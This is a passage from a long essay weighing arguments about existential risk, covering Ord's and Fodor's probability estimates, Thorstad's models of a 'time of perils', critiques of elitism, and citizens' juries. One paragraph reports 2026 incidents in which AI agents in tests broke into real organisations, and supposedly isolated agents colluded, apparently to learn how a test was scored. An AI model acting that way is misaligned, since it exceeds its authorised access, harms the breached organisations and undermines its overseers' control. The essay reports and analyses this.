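Fodor's best argument concerns the first condition. If the smallest viable human population is about 7,000, a pathogen would have to cause the deaths of more than 99.9999% of people. The deadliest readily transmissible disease he knows of, the Zaire strain of Ebola, kills around 90% of those it infects. The Black Death killed up to half the population in parts of Europe without ending civilisation there. He also thinks nobody could build such a pathogen without testing it on large numbers of people, which would be hard to hide.

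But Ord's estimate is broader than Fodor's, since it includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, which might not require killing nearly as many people. Multiplying five small guesses also makes the result very sensitive to each of them. Doubling all five would multiply the result by 32. Fodor uses the same method for AI, with one step at 50% and three at 10%, and gets one in 2,000. Raising the three later steps to 50% would give about 6%, which is close to Ord's one in ten. The two men disagree mainly about whether a very capable AI system would have a reason to take power, be able to take it, and keep it for good. Writing down the steps makes this disagreement clear but doesn't settle it.

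Fodor says that nobody should take his numbers very seriously, so a safer criticism is that Ord hasn't given enough evidence for his own. *exaggerating the risks part 13 ord on biorisk* argues that the case in *The Precipice* doesn't support his estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics. It also notes that many of the estimates published by the researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie are orders of magnitude lower than those of leading figures in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. If this criticism is right, readers should be less sure of Ord's figure, but they don't have to accept Fodor's.

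### Evidence other than survival

People can learn about a risk without waiting for the catastrophe. Near misses, for example, are evidence both of the danger and of how well it is being prevented. If there had been ten crises since 1945, each with a 10% chance of nuclear war (the low end of Ord's range for the Cuban Missile Crisis), the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been about 35%. With thirty such crises, it would have been about 4%. Someone who finds thirty near misses in the archives should therefore suspect that most were less dangerous than they looked, perhaps because there were more safeguards against war than the records show.

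Incident records, like records of near misses, are incomplete because people learn of some events late and never learn of others. The story of B-59 became widely known only decades afterwards. A rise in reported laboratory accidents could mean more accidents or better reporting, so it helps to look at events that are hard to hide, or to have outsiders count the accidents.

Forecasts with dates can also be tested, if there are enough of them. When a forecaster gives a single event a one-in-six chance, neither outcome can refute the forecast. But if the forecaster gives one in six to sixty separate events, about ten should happen, and thirty would be strong evidence against the forecasts. The events could be less severe than extinction, such as outbreaks from laboratories, failures of arms treaties, or AI systems escaping their controls. Ord made a dated forecast in *The Precipice* when he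 wrote that war between great powers during the decade seemed "almost unthinkable", and anyone can check it in 2030.

A poor record on such questions would be a reason to distrust a forecaster's view of extinction, but a good record might not mean the forecaster can predict an event with no precedent. Experts' long-range forecasts can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. When a subset was asked about occupations instead of tasks, the date for a 50% chance was 2138.

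In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reconsidered four of his estimates in light of developments since he wrote the book. He lowered the risk from climate change partly because emissions were running well below the worst of the standard scenarios, on which many of the direst predictions depend. Scientists had also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme warming less likely. People had reduced the danger itself by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been, whereas the narrower warming range was a change in what people knew about the danger.

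Ord judged that the risk from nuclear war had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. He found that some changes had raised the risks from pandemics and AI while others had lowered them. Several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected to wait at least two, but governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. Ord had also expected people to unite against a clear and present danger. He says they did so for a few months, then split along the usual national and political lines.

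These revisions are the best answer to the charge that nothing could change a proponent's mind. Ord changed his mind in response to particular events, and he treated the vaccines as good news rather than luck. But he gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. Estimates that coarse can stay the same through a pandemic, a war in Europe and the arrival of ChatGPT. He could make them easier to test by saying in advance which events over the next five years would lead him to double or halve them.

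The evidence on AI has changed most since then. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi argued that AI systems had shown none of the properties that a takeover would require: sustained self-improvement (systems repeatedly designing better systems), autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that nobody can correct. People had designed every major advance of 2023 to 2025, he wrote, and nobody had observed an "intelligence explosion" in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good described one. He concluded that this long absence should make people more sceptical.

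The sixty years are weaker evidence than they seem. No computer in 1985 could have redesigned itself whether or not Good was right, so the fact that none did doesn't count against him. Only the last few years, when systems could write software and carry out long tasks, are much of a test of his claim.

Part of El Louadi's claim stopped being true in 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic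 also said in September that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models for the rating.

It is now hard to deny that AI systems can act on their own in ways their developers never authorised. El Louadi is still right that nobody has seen a runaway cycle of self-improvement or a lethal failure that people couldn't correct. The incidents of unauthorised action should raise anyone's estimate of the chance that controls will fail in a more capable system, but they provide little evidence about how likely such a failure would be to cause an existential catastrophe.

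### If the danger is only temporary

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high level of existential risk today usually makes reducing it less important. He assumes for the sake of argument that the risk is 20% per century, and asks what it would be worth to cut this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of a catastrophe that ends everything. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20% and 999 at 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f* × *v*, whatever the initial risk. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth lowers the chance of catastrophe more than cutting a 2% risk by a tenth, but the future it protects is likely to be shorter. The two effects cancel out, so either cut is worth a tenth of a century.

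Even if later centuries are more valuable, reducing a high risk has limited value. If a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century when the risk is 20% per century, but 50 centuries when it is 0.2%. If all centuries are equally valuable, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century when the starting risk is 20%. Thorstad concludes that if the risk is high now, the best argument that reducing it has "astronomical value" is that the risk will soon fall to a very low level.

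This is the time of perils that Sagan described. In Thorstad's version, the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and then drops permanently to a much lower level, *r*<sub>l</sub>. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)<sup>*N* − 1</sup> × *V*<sub>safe</sub>

where *V*<sub>safe</sub> is the value of the future once the danger has passed, *v*(1 − *r*<sub>l</sub>)/*r*<sub>l</sub>. The first part is the gain during the perilous centuries and can never exceed *v*. The second part is the gain from being more likely to reach safety. With two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, the first part is 0.1 × 0.36, or about 0.04 centuries' worth. The second is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999, or about 16.

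Thorstad's results for a tenth off a 20% risk, in centuries' worth of value, are:

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing the risk is very valuable only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same daily chance for a year. The person facing one dangerous weekend should do almost anything to improve the odds, because a long life may follow. Someone facing a whole year of that danger will almost certainly die before it ends, and might do better to enjoy the time that remains.

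### Whether wisdom could end it

Believers in the time of perils need a reason to expect the risk to fall so far. They usually think it is high now because technology has become so destructive, but future technology will probably be even more powerful. Sagan and Ord answer that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad complains in *High risk, low reward* that this answer is "thin on details". He thinks neither of them adequately explains what becoming wise involves, why we should expect a dramatic increase in wisdom, or how that increase would quickly end the danger and leave the risk very low afterwards.

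Bostrom imagined an optimist who expects humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about distant probabilities. Thorstad finds this expectation reasonable but thinks the improvement would be far too small, since familiar and moderate trends are unlikely to cut a risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Ord's civilisational virtues are more promising, because humanity as a whole could become more patient or united even if the average person didn't. Thorstad tests two of these virtues.

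Unity would make governments act for all of humanity instead of for their own citizens, but China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's people. Even a country with only 5% would be acting for a group just twenty times larger, so existential risk could become at most twenty times more important to it. Thorstad calls this "nothing to sneeze at" but still orders of magnitude too little. Even on the generous assumption that risk fell in the same proportion, 20% would become 1%, and the best figure in that row of the table is 1.6 centuries.

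This test leaves out much of what unity would do. If rival governments merged, or could verify each other's promises, they would lose their main reason for an arms race. The twentyfold limit on how much weight a government gives the risk doesn't limit how far cooperation could reduce it. Thorstad could still ask how the world would get from today's rivalries to that degree of unity within a century or two.

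More patient governments would give more weight to people who don't yet exist. Short election cycles discourage this, though commissioners for future generations can partly offset their effect. Thorstad grants that such reforms have led to more attention to climate change, but he doubts they could persuade a largely impatient public to make great sacrifices for people in the far future. He expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

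On Ord's own numbers, so much patience may not be necessary. At a steady hazard of one in six per century, a child born today would have about a 14% chance of seeing an existential catastrophe within an 80-year life. Ordinary concern for oneself and one's children would justify a large effort to prevent that. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be cheap enough that their benefits to people alive now justify them, and his models give little reason to reject those measures.

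His criticism therefore applies to step 4, the claim that more wisdom would lower the danger, because nobody has shown how wisdom would lower it far enough or for long enough. It also applies to the belief that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, reducing poverty. It doesn't show that the risk is low today, since he starts by assuming a 20% risk. He accepts that some combination of virtues might be enough, and objects only that nobody has made the case in detail. He is also unconvinced that economic growth or the settlement of space would end the dangerous period, and he leaves aside the possibility that AI might end it.

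### How much chance of safety is enough

Defenders of risk reduction can reply that they need only a reasonable chance that a time of perils will end in safety, not proof. In the table's most favourable case, two perilous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.01%, and the cut is worth 160 centuries. Someone who gives that outcome a probability of 1%, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20% for ever, should value the cut at about 1.7 centuries, which is 17 times what it would be worth with no chance of safety.

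The same reasoning shows that averaging the possible levels of risk is a mistake, because a small probability of lasting safety can account for nearly all the expected value of the future. If the risk per century is equally likely to be 20% forever or 0.01% forever, the average is about 10%. A constant 10% risk would give the future an expected value of nine centuries. But the actual expected value is about 5,000 centuries, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is 0.01%, and at that level humanity would last about 10,000 centuries on average.

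It also matters whether a danger recurs. Someone could use nuclear weapons in any year for as long as they exist. But some people think that most of the risk from building the first AI systems more capable than humans would come during a single transition. If they are right, the risk could fall steeply afterwards without humanity becoming much wiser.

The reply is weaker if the chance of reaching safety is one in 100,000 instead of 1%. The hope of safety then adds less than 2% to the value of the cut in risk, unless the safe centuries would be far better than the present one. So defenders still need to argue that the chance isn't negligible, and showing that safety is conceivable isn't enough. If their argument relies on vaccines, treaties or a single dangerous transition, it supports reducing the risk but not the claim that wisdom is what reduces it.

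## Who judges whether society is mature enough

People who call the wisdom gap argument elitist may be objecting that the word "humanity" hides the few people who actually create the danger, or that the argument requires someone to judge everyone else's maturity when nobody has been given that role. If a handful of governments and companies are to blame, writers can name them and keep most of the argument. But that doesn't answer the second objection, because critics can still ask what entitles Ord, Harris or anyone else to judge other people's wisdom.

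### Humanity as one young person

Ord's comparison of humanity to a single sixteen-year-old shows how much harm a mistake could now do. It also assumes that whoever decides to take a risk enjoys the thrill and suffers the injury, as a reckless teenager does. In a population, the people who decide are often not the people who get hurt. The people of Rongelap Atoll had no say in the American hydrogen bomb test of March 1954, whose fallout burned them. Saying that humanity was imprudent that day blames the islanders along with the government that set off the bomb.

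The philosopher William MacAskill uses almost the same image in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), describing humanity as an imprudent teenager. He also asks readers to imagine living every human life in turn, from prehistory to the end of time. In *The Weight of Forever*, a review of the book, Wolfendale objects that this thought experiment turns duties to other people into a kind of self-interest. He thinks morality may make the same demands on each of us, and sometimes require us to cooperate, but shouldn't compel us to act as if we were one person. A person can reasonably give up a hobby to pursue a career, but if humanity does the equivalent, some people lose their own projects to a plan that others prefer.

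Wolfendale contrasts MacAskill's idea of growing up with Immanuel Kant's. Kant described the Enlightenment as humanity's emergence from a self-imposed immaturity, by which he meant relying on others to do one's thinking. For Kant, people become mature by judging for themselves, so a society that waited for experts to certify its maturity would show that it was still immature. Wolfendale adds that each generation has to decide again how to live and may break with earlier decisions.

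Wolfendale's criticism applies less to Ord's main argument than to MacAskill's larger ambitions. He accepts that we owe our descendants protection from foreseeable harm, which includes extinction. Preventing extinction doesn't require everyone to share a plan for the next million years. But Ord does need to describe the danger without implying that the islanders and the bomb-makers are equally responsible for it.

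### Kemp on who creates the danger

Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), traces nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to the same source, which CSER quotes him as calling "secretive, unchecked, power". In an article for the BBC he called the people responsible "agents of doom". In the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he objects directly to the language of "humanity". He says that a very small number of rich and powerful groups produce these threats, including the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry, and denies that human nature is to blame.

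Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) makes a historical case for this view. He uses "Goliath" to mean a society in which one person or group dominates the rest through its ability to inflict violence. According to Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame*, Kemp traces such societies to three conditions: resources that rulers can see, store and steal, such as grain; weapons that a few people can monopolise; and land that is hard to leave. If violence and domination came naturally to everyone, people should have fought wars long before those conditions existed. But Kemp cites a survey of nearly 3,000 skeletons from more than 400 Palaeolithic sites, in which the anthropologists Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli found only one case of mass conflict.

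The Palaeolithic skeletons are reasonable evidence that large-scale war is not a constant of human life, but poor evidence of how wisely people would handle a hydrogen bomb, because nobody then had anything like one. Foragers might have been peaceful but careless, and their mistakes could harm only a few people.

Kemp also thinks hierarchies promote the wrong people. In *Historiker Luke Kemp über Zivilisationen*, an interview with the German newspaper taz, he says about 1% of people meet the clinical criteria for psychopathy, compared with 3–21% of those in parliaments and boardrooms. The top of that range is seven times the bottom, so nobody seems to know the real figure. Even at 21%, nearly four in five leaders would not be psychopaths, and such leaders have also built nuclear arsenals.

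Kemp's account of competition explains more. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that Goliaths spread because they were better at war, even though they were often worse for the people living in them. They had larger populations and better weapons, and were willing to exploit people and land in ways that more equal societies refused to. Societies that held back risked being conquered. Inside each Goliath, wealth bought lobbyists, dependants and influence over public opinion, which brought more power and wealth. If this is right, replacing today's leaders with kinder ones would help only until a rival forced them to compete or leave.

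Kemp's "small groups" describe the danger from some technologies better than others. They fit nuclear weapons best. Only nine countries have them, the United States and Russia hold nearly 90% of the warheads, and in the United States the president alone can order their use. Climate change is harder to attribute to a small group. The 2017 *Carbon Majors* report by CDP, a charity that collects companies' environmental data, linked 100 fossil fuel producers to 71% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988. But about nine-tenths of those emissions came from customers burning the fuel, so the companies' own operations accounted for only about 7% of the world's industrial emissions. Kemp can answer that the producers lobbied to keep their customers dependent on fossil fuels, but those customers include most people in rich countries.

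Engineered pandemics fit his argument least well. If an AI system could coach ordinary people through making a pathogen, as Amodei fears, anyone might be the next attacker. The few companies that built the system would share the responsibility, but a government that controlled only those companies would still have to deal with everyone who already had a copy of the system.

Research on AI risk does seem to leave out the powerful. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few discussed politics, the power of large technology companies, or people's ability to shape the technology. Many described AI itself as the agent that might seize control. The review covered only papers from two academic databases, and much of the debate happens in books and on blogs, so it shows a gap in one part of the literature.

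Most proponents could accept Kemp's correction. They could say that the people who control the most dangerous technologies face too little restraint from everyone else, rather than that humanity lacks the wisdom to control its power. Destructive power has still grown, and the chance of catastrophe may still be high, but the remedy is different. A foolish public would need education, patience or better habits of thought, but if a few institutions impose risks that the public would have refused, the public needs more power over those institutions, and it may already be wise enough to use it.

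### Whose idea of a good future

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, turn from the people who create existential risks to the people who study them. They say that one outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", has dominated the field since Bostrom's papers of the early 2000s. They describe it as a combination of three beliefs:

- Transhumanism holds that there is value in exploring ways of living beyond the human, for example through much longer lives, greater intelligence or digital minds.
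- Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, so adding happy people makes the world better.
- Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, we ought to choose whatever is likely to have the best effects on the far future.

Together these beliefs make the far future enormously important. Bostrom gives 10<sup>54</sup> as one estimate of how many people might live in it. He calculates that if there is even a 1% chance this figure is right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. These beliefs also make some peaceful futures count as disasters. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, even if it lives fairly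 and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology.

Cremer and Kemp say that few people hold these views. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Philosophers and transhumanists are both unusual groups, so we can't infer from either survey how many people in the general public hold these views. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that better surveys are needed and that studies of how ordinary people value future lives have had mixed results.

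Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unrepresentative view may be true, but they object to a small group relying on one contested view when its advice affects everybody. They use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that holds decision-making power and that random selection would be unlikely to produce. Existential risk researchers might reply that they only write papers. Cremer and Kemp answer that a British prime minister has cited Ord, that a report by the United Nations secretary-general discusses existential risk, and that think tanks carry the field's advice to ministers.

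Ord tries to stay neutral about values by leaving the question of what humanity's potential is to the long reflection. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can protect humanity's potential without first having some idea of what it includes. They also ask who Ord means by "we" when he writes that "we" will have time to think once "we" have steered humanity to safety. Slower technological progress looks like a loss to someone who hopes to overcome the limits of human biology, but a relief to someone who fears what the next technology will do.

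They accept that some dangers, such as an asteroid strike, would be bad on almost any view. Most ethical theories agree that extinction would be bad, though they disagree about why. The charge of unrepresentative values is therefore strong against a definition of existential risk that includes a failure to settle space, but weak against one limited to extinction. It has some force against Ord's definition, which counts the permanent loss of agriculture and cities as an existential catastrophe. People who value equality or a simple life more than technological progress might disagree.

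Their remedies follow from this:

1. Researchers should study the probability of extinction or global catastrophe separately from the ethical questions of how bad extinction would be and which kinds of society are good.
2. They should state the moral and factual assumptions behind their estimates.
3. They should borrow better methods from fields such as climate science and disaster research. Those fields ask how exposed people are to a hazard and how one failure leads to another, as well as how deadly the hazard is.
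4. They should recruit people with different values and backgrounds, and put their policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

Cremer and Kemp think the field would be more cautious if it were more representative. Critics often call the field elitist for nearly the opposite reason, that they want governments to leave technology alone. In *The Precipice*, Ord treats AI as the largest risk but recommends research on safe advanced AI. Cremer and Kemp criticise the book for not recommending instead that AI development be delayed, stopped or democratically controlled. They suspect that a vision of the future that depends on advanced technology makes a ban look like a disaster in itself.

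Another version of the charge concerns the researchers' backgrounds. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) summarises a quarrel between people who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who worry about losing control of advanced AI. The first group describes the second as mostly highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds, and suspects that they fear extinction because little else that AI does is likely to hurt them. The second group replies that a person's background doesn't refute an argument, and that its critics often insult it instead of explaining why the danger is small.

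The reply is correct but incomplete. A homogeneous group can be right about a virus or a bomb, but if its members share the same experiences, they may also share the same mistakes. Agreement on a probability among fifty of them is weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people who reached it separately. Bristow and colleagues also find that the two groups support many of the same policies and that both worry about competitive pressure and unaccountable companies.

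### Ranking people by stage of development

The writers Cremer and Kemp criticise mostly say that humanity as a whole is immature. Other writers say which people are more mature. In *On Liberty* (1859), a defence of personal freedom, John Stuart Mill denied the right to liberty to children, and also to "backward" societies because he thought they were like children. He wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed to improve them and actually did. Mill had worked for the East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858.

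In the twentieth century psychologists began to study stages of moral growth more scientifically. Lawrence Kohlberg asked people to reason about dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife, and sorted their reasoning into six stages. People at the lowest stage want to avoid punishment, while those at the highest follow universal principles. The American writer Ken Wilber applied a similar scheme to whole societies. In *A Theory of Everything* (2000), he used a system called Spiral Dynamics, which ranks outlooks by colour, and put less than 2% of people at the "second tier", where they could appreciate what every earlier outlook had to offer. Readers who find the scheme persuasive will probably suspect that they belong to this small group themselves.

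Not all of these writers want the more advanced people to rule. In *The Listening Society* (2017), Hanzi Freinacht (a pen name) argues that a welfare state should support the psychological growth of all its citizens through a public programme of education and care. Voters could accept or reject the programme, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as growth.

Researchers have found good reasons to distrust the rankings. Carol Gilligan pointed out in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that Kohlberg had built his stages from a study of boys, and argued that his scoring undervalued reasoning about care and relationships. In 1985 John Snarey reviewed 45 studies that had used Kohlberg's method in 27 countries. He found the lower stages nearly everywhere, but the highest kind of reasoning mainly among urban or middle-class people and not in traditional village societies. Snarey thought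 the scheme missed principles it had not been designed to recognise, such as the collective solidarity of people on an Israeli kibbutz, so the results need not mean that villagers are morally less developed.

Zachary Stein, a philosopher of education who has worked on tests of adult development, rejects what he calls the "growth-to-goodness" assumption, that people at a later stage of development are better people. Someone who can coordinate many abstract ideas may use the ability to justify cruelty. People also perform at different levels on different tasks, and do better with support than without it, so assigning a single overall level to a person, let alone a culture, can mislead. Stein doesn't want to abandon measurement, but in his work on educational testing he objects to tests that merely sort people rather than help them learn.

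His criticism is especially useful because he shares the worry that people are poorly prepared for the problems that technology brings. A person can believe, without ranking anyone by maturity, that adults should keep learning and that better education would make society safer. Proponents of the wisdom gap argument don't need such a ranking, but Pollock's contrast between humanity's technical maturity and its "emotional-spiritual" maturity makes one tempting because it leads readers to ask who has already matured.

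### The expert/boss fallacy

Suppose some people really are wiser than the rest. The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that it still wouldn't follow that they should be in charge. The case for rule by the wise, or "epistocracy", has three steps:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that doesn't depend on who makes them.
2. A few people know better than the rest which decisions those are.
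3. So those few should have authority over the rest.

Estlund accepts step 1 and is willing to grant step 2. He denies that step 3 follows, and calls the mistake the expert/boss fallacy. Being likely to be right makes someone an expert, but it doesn't give them a boss's power to create duties for other people by giving orders. A doctor may know that a patient ought to stop smoking, which gives the patient a good reason to listen but doesn't give the doctor a right to search the patient's house for cigarettes.

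Estlund then argues that expertise gives one person authority over another only if there is a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Nobody has found a test of wisdom that meets this condition. Even formal education, which looks like the most neutral test, does not meet it, because educated people may share biases that come with their class or race and that no exam detects. A citizen can therefore reasonably object to being ruled by the educated, even if the educated know more.

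Saying that society is unwise doesn't commit this fallacy, because the claim is about how well society handles its power, not who should hold it. The fallacy requires two more claims, that "we" who have noticed the problem are wiser and that "we" should decide. Both need an argument. People can notice a failing that they share, as a tired driver can tell that he is too tired to drive. And the more thoroughly one believes that humanity is immature, the harder it is to find anyone mature enough to put in charge.

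Mill committed the fallacy openly when he treated one society's supposed maturity as a licence to govern another, but Ord and Harris do not commit it. Ord's reserved seats for future generations and the Taiwanese system that Harris praises would both work within a democracy. Both men also count themselves among the immature by writing "we" and "our" when they describe the problem. That wording proves little by itself, since someone can say "we have been foolish" and still reserve the important decisions for a select group. A better test is whether people who lose a policy argument can vote the winners out.

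Someone with no official power does sometimes seem entitled to give orders. Estlund imagines a plane crash after which a flight attendant tells a passenger to help with the injured. The passenger never agreed to obey her, but it would be wrong to refuse. Someone who thinks existential risk is an emergency might claim the same authority. The comparison holds only if the danger is obvious, the orders would clearly help, and there is no time to consult anybody. Informed people looking at the same evidence about AI may differ by a factor of a thousand over the risk, whereas passengers at a crash will agree that people are hurt. People have also had years to discuss that risk.

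Estlund's point also applies to the people who build dangerous technology. If nobody restrains a laboratory or an AI company, its managers decide how much risk everyone else will bear. They may understand the technology far better than the public does, but that doesn't give them the authority to decide either. So people who ask "who are you to say that we should stop?" can be asked what entitles them to say that we should go on. These challenges don't show which policy is safer, but together they suggest that a decision affecting everybody should be made by a body that everybody can accept.

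### Asking the public

Kemp proposes a jury as such a body. He imagines that a hundred Americans chosen by lottery, instead of the War Department, had decided in 1945 whether to hold the Trinity test, the first test of an atomic bomb. Germany had already surrendered, and some physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Kemp told Wismayer that the jury would almost certainly have said no. Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he told first-year students that citizen juries briefed by experts could likewise have a say in decisions about AI that are now left to private companies.

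Kemp may be overconfident about Trinity. In an August 1945 Gallup poll, 85% of Americans approved of using atomic bombs on Japanese cities. They answered after the event, without a briefing, at the end of a terrible war, so they were not in the position of Kemp's jurors. But he can't assume that ordinary citizens will always be more cautious than their government. The jurors would also have heard from physicists whose calculations made igniting the atmosphere look practically impossible, and from officers who expected the bomb to save American lives.

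The majority view among 100 randomly chosen people will usually match that of a large population unless opinion is closely divided. If 60% of citizens would vote yes after hearing the evidence, there is less than a 2% chance that fewer than 50 of 100 randomly chosen jurors would do so. If 52% would vote yes, the chance is about 31%. These chances are nearly the same whether the jurors come from one country or the whole world. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly used a lottery to recruit 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change. They presented the results at the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow, but the assembly had no power to make anyone act on them.

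Cremer and Kemp expect such bodies to decide better as well as more fairly. They cite a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals, which Landemore also builds on. The theorem needs strong assumptions. All the solvers have to be fairly capable and agree on which solutions are better. A panel of engineers with different training might meet both conditions when looking for a leak. Citizens who disagree about whether a future without cities would be a catastrophe don't meet the second condition, and their disagreement is the reason Cremer and Kemp want an assembly. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem has little to do with diversity.

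They also argue from history that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and that citizens' assemblies have recommended ambitious action on climate change. Kemp adds that more equal societies survive crises better, citing the growing inequality that preceded the collapse of nearly every Goliath he studied. But collapsing societies often become unequal for reasons that also weaken them in other ways, so inequality may be a symptom of collapse as well as a cause. These societies also never had to decide whether to build something that could kill everyone.

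A government's response to a citizens' assembly matters at least as much as how the assembly deliberates. France chose 150 citizens by lot for a climate convention, which made 149 proposals in June 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three and his government later weakened others. An elected president arguably had the right to do that. But the episode shows that a citizens' jury without binding powers would restrain an AI company only if a government chose to follow its advice.

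Future people can't sit on any jury, although they would lose the most in an existential catastrophe. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to speak as though they were living there in 2060. They tended to favour plans with larger burdens now and benefits later. The method brings future people's interests into the discussion, but present-day people still decide what those interests are, and nobody from 2060 can correct them. Letting a representative for future generations veto laws would again raise the question of who gave that person the authority. Ord's suggestion of reserved seats in a legislature is easier to defend, because the holders could argue and vote but other members could still outvote them.

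### What opinion polls show

Surveys suggest that people outside a small circle of intellectuals also want to slow AI. If only those intellectuals wanted to slow a dangerous technology, elected governments would have good reason to ignore them.

In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published results from its 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Pew asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. "Not far enough" was the answer of 58% of the public and 56% of the experts, while 21% of the public chose "too far". The two groups differed much more in how they felt about AI's growing use in daily life, with 51% of the public more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of the experts.

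Gallup asked 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 to choose between AI rules and faster development. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted it to develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans chose the rules.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI that autumn. It found that 64% thought nobody should build it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for such limits and chose the wording, and few people will say they want something built before it is safe. Those who chose "until proven safe" might also disagree about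 what counts as proof.

Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and reported in 2025 that 70% thought AI needed regulation. The survey covers much more of humanity than the American polls, but its result is weaker because someone can favour regulating AI without wanting to slow it down.

These answers are strong evidence against the idea that only a minority favours caution about AI. They don't show that the public accepts the wisdom gap argument, since a person who fears for her job or her privacy would give many of the same answers as one who fears extinction. They also don't support the techno-utopian values that Cremer and Kemp criticise. None of the questions asked people to accept lower wages or wait longer for a new medicine, and support might fall if a real policy required either.

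Even well-informed, lasting support wouldn't make a slowdown wise. Estlund compares democratic decisions to the verdicts of a fair jury, which people have a duty to respect although juries are sometimes wrong. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the country's nuclear power stations, and most Germans agreed. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that coal plants had replaced much of the lost electricity and that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. They judged that the cost far exceeded the benefit of avoiding nuclear accidents and waste.

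## Whether the argument serves those who make it

People who warn that technology has outrun wisdom can profit from being believed. An AI company that calls its product dangerous also tells customers that the product is powerful, so the warning works as an advertisement. If the company asks for safety rules, it may get rules that it can easily afford to follow and its smaller rivals can't. Campaigners and academics who describe the danger well may win a reputation, a book contract or a grant.

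Critics often treat these three charges as one, but evidence for one may not support the others. Ord has no AI model to sell, and the head of a large AI company has little need for a grant. Of the three, journalists and sceptical researchers make the advertising charge most casually. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a "positioning statement". Scientific American reported that sceptics saw business strategy in Anthropic's warnings about AI that builds its own successors, and that Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train".

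### The humane technology movement

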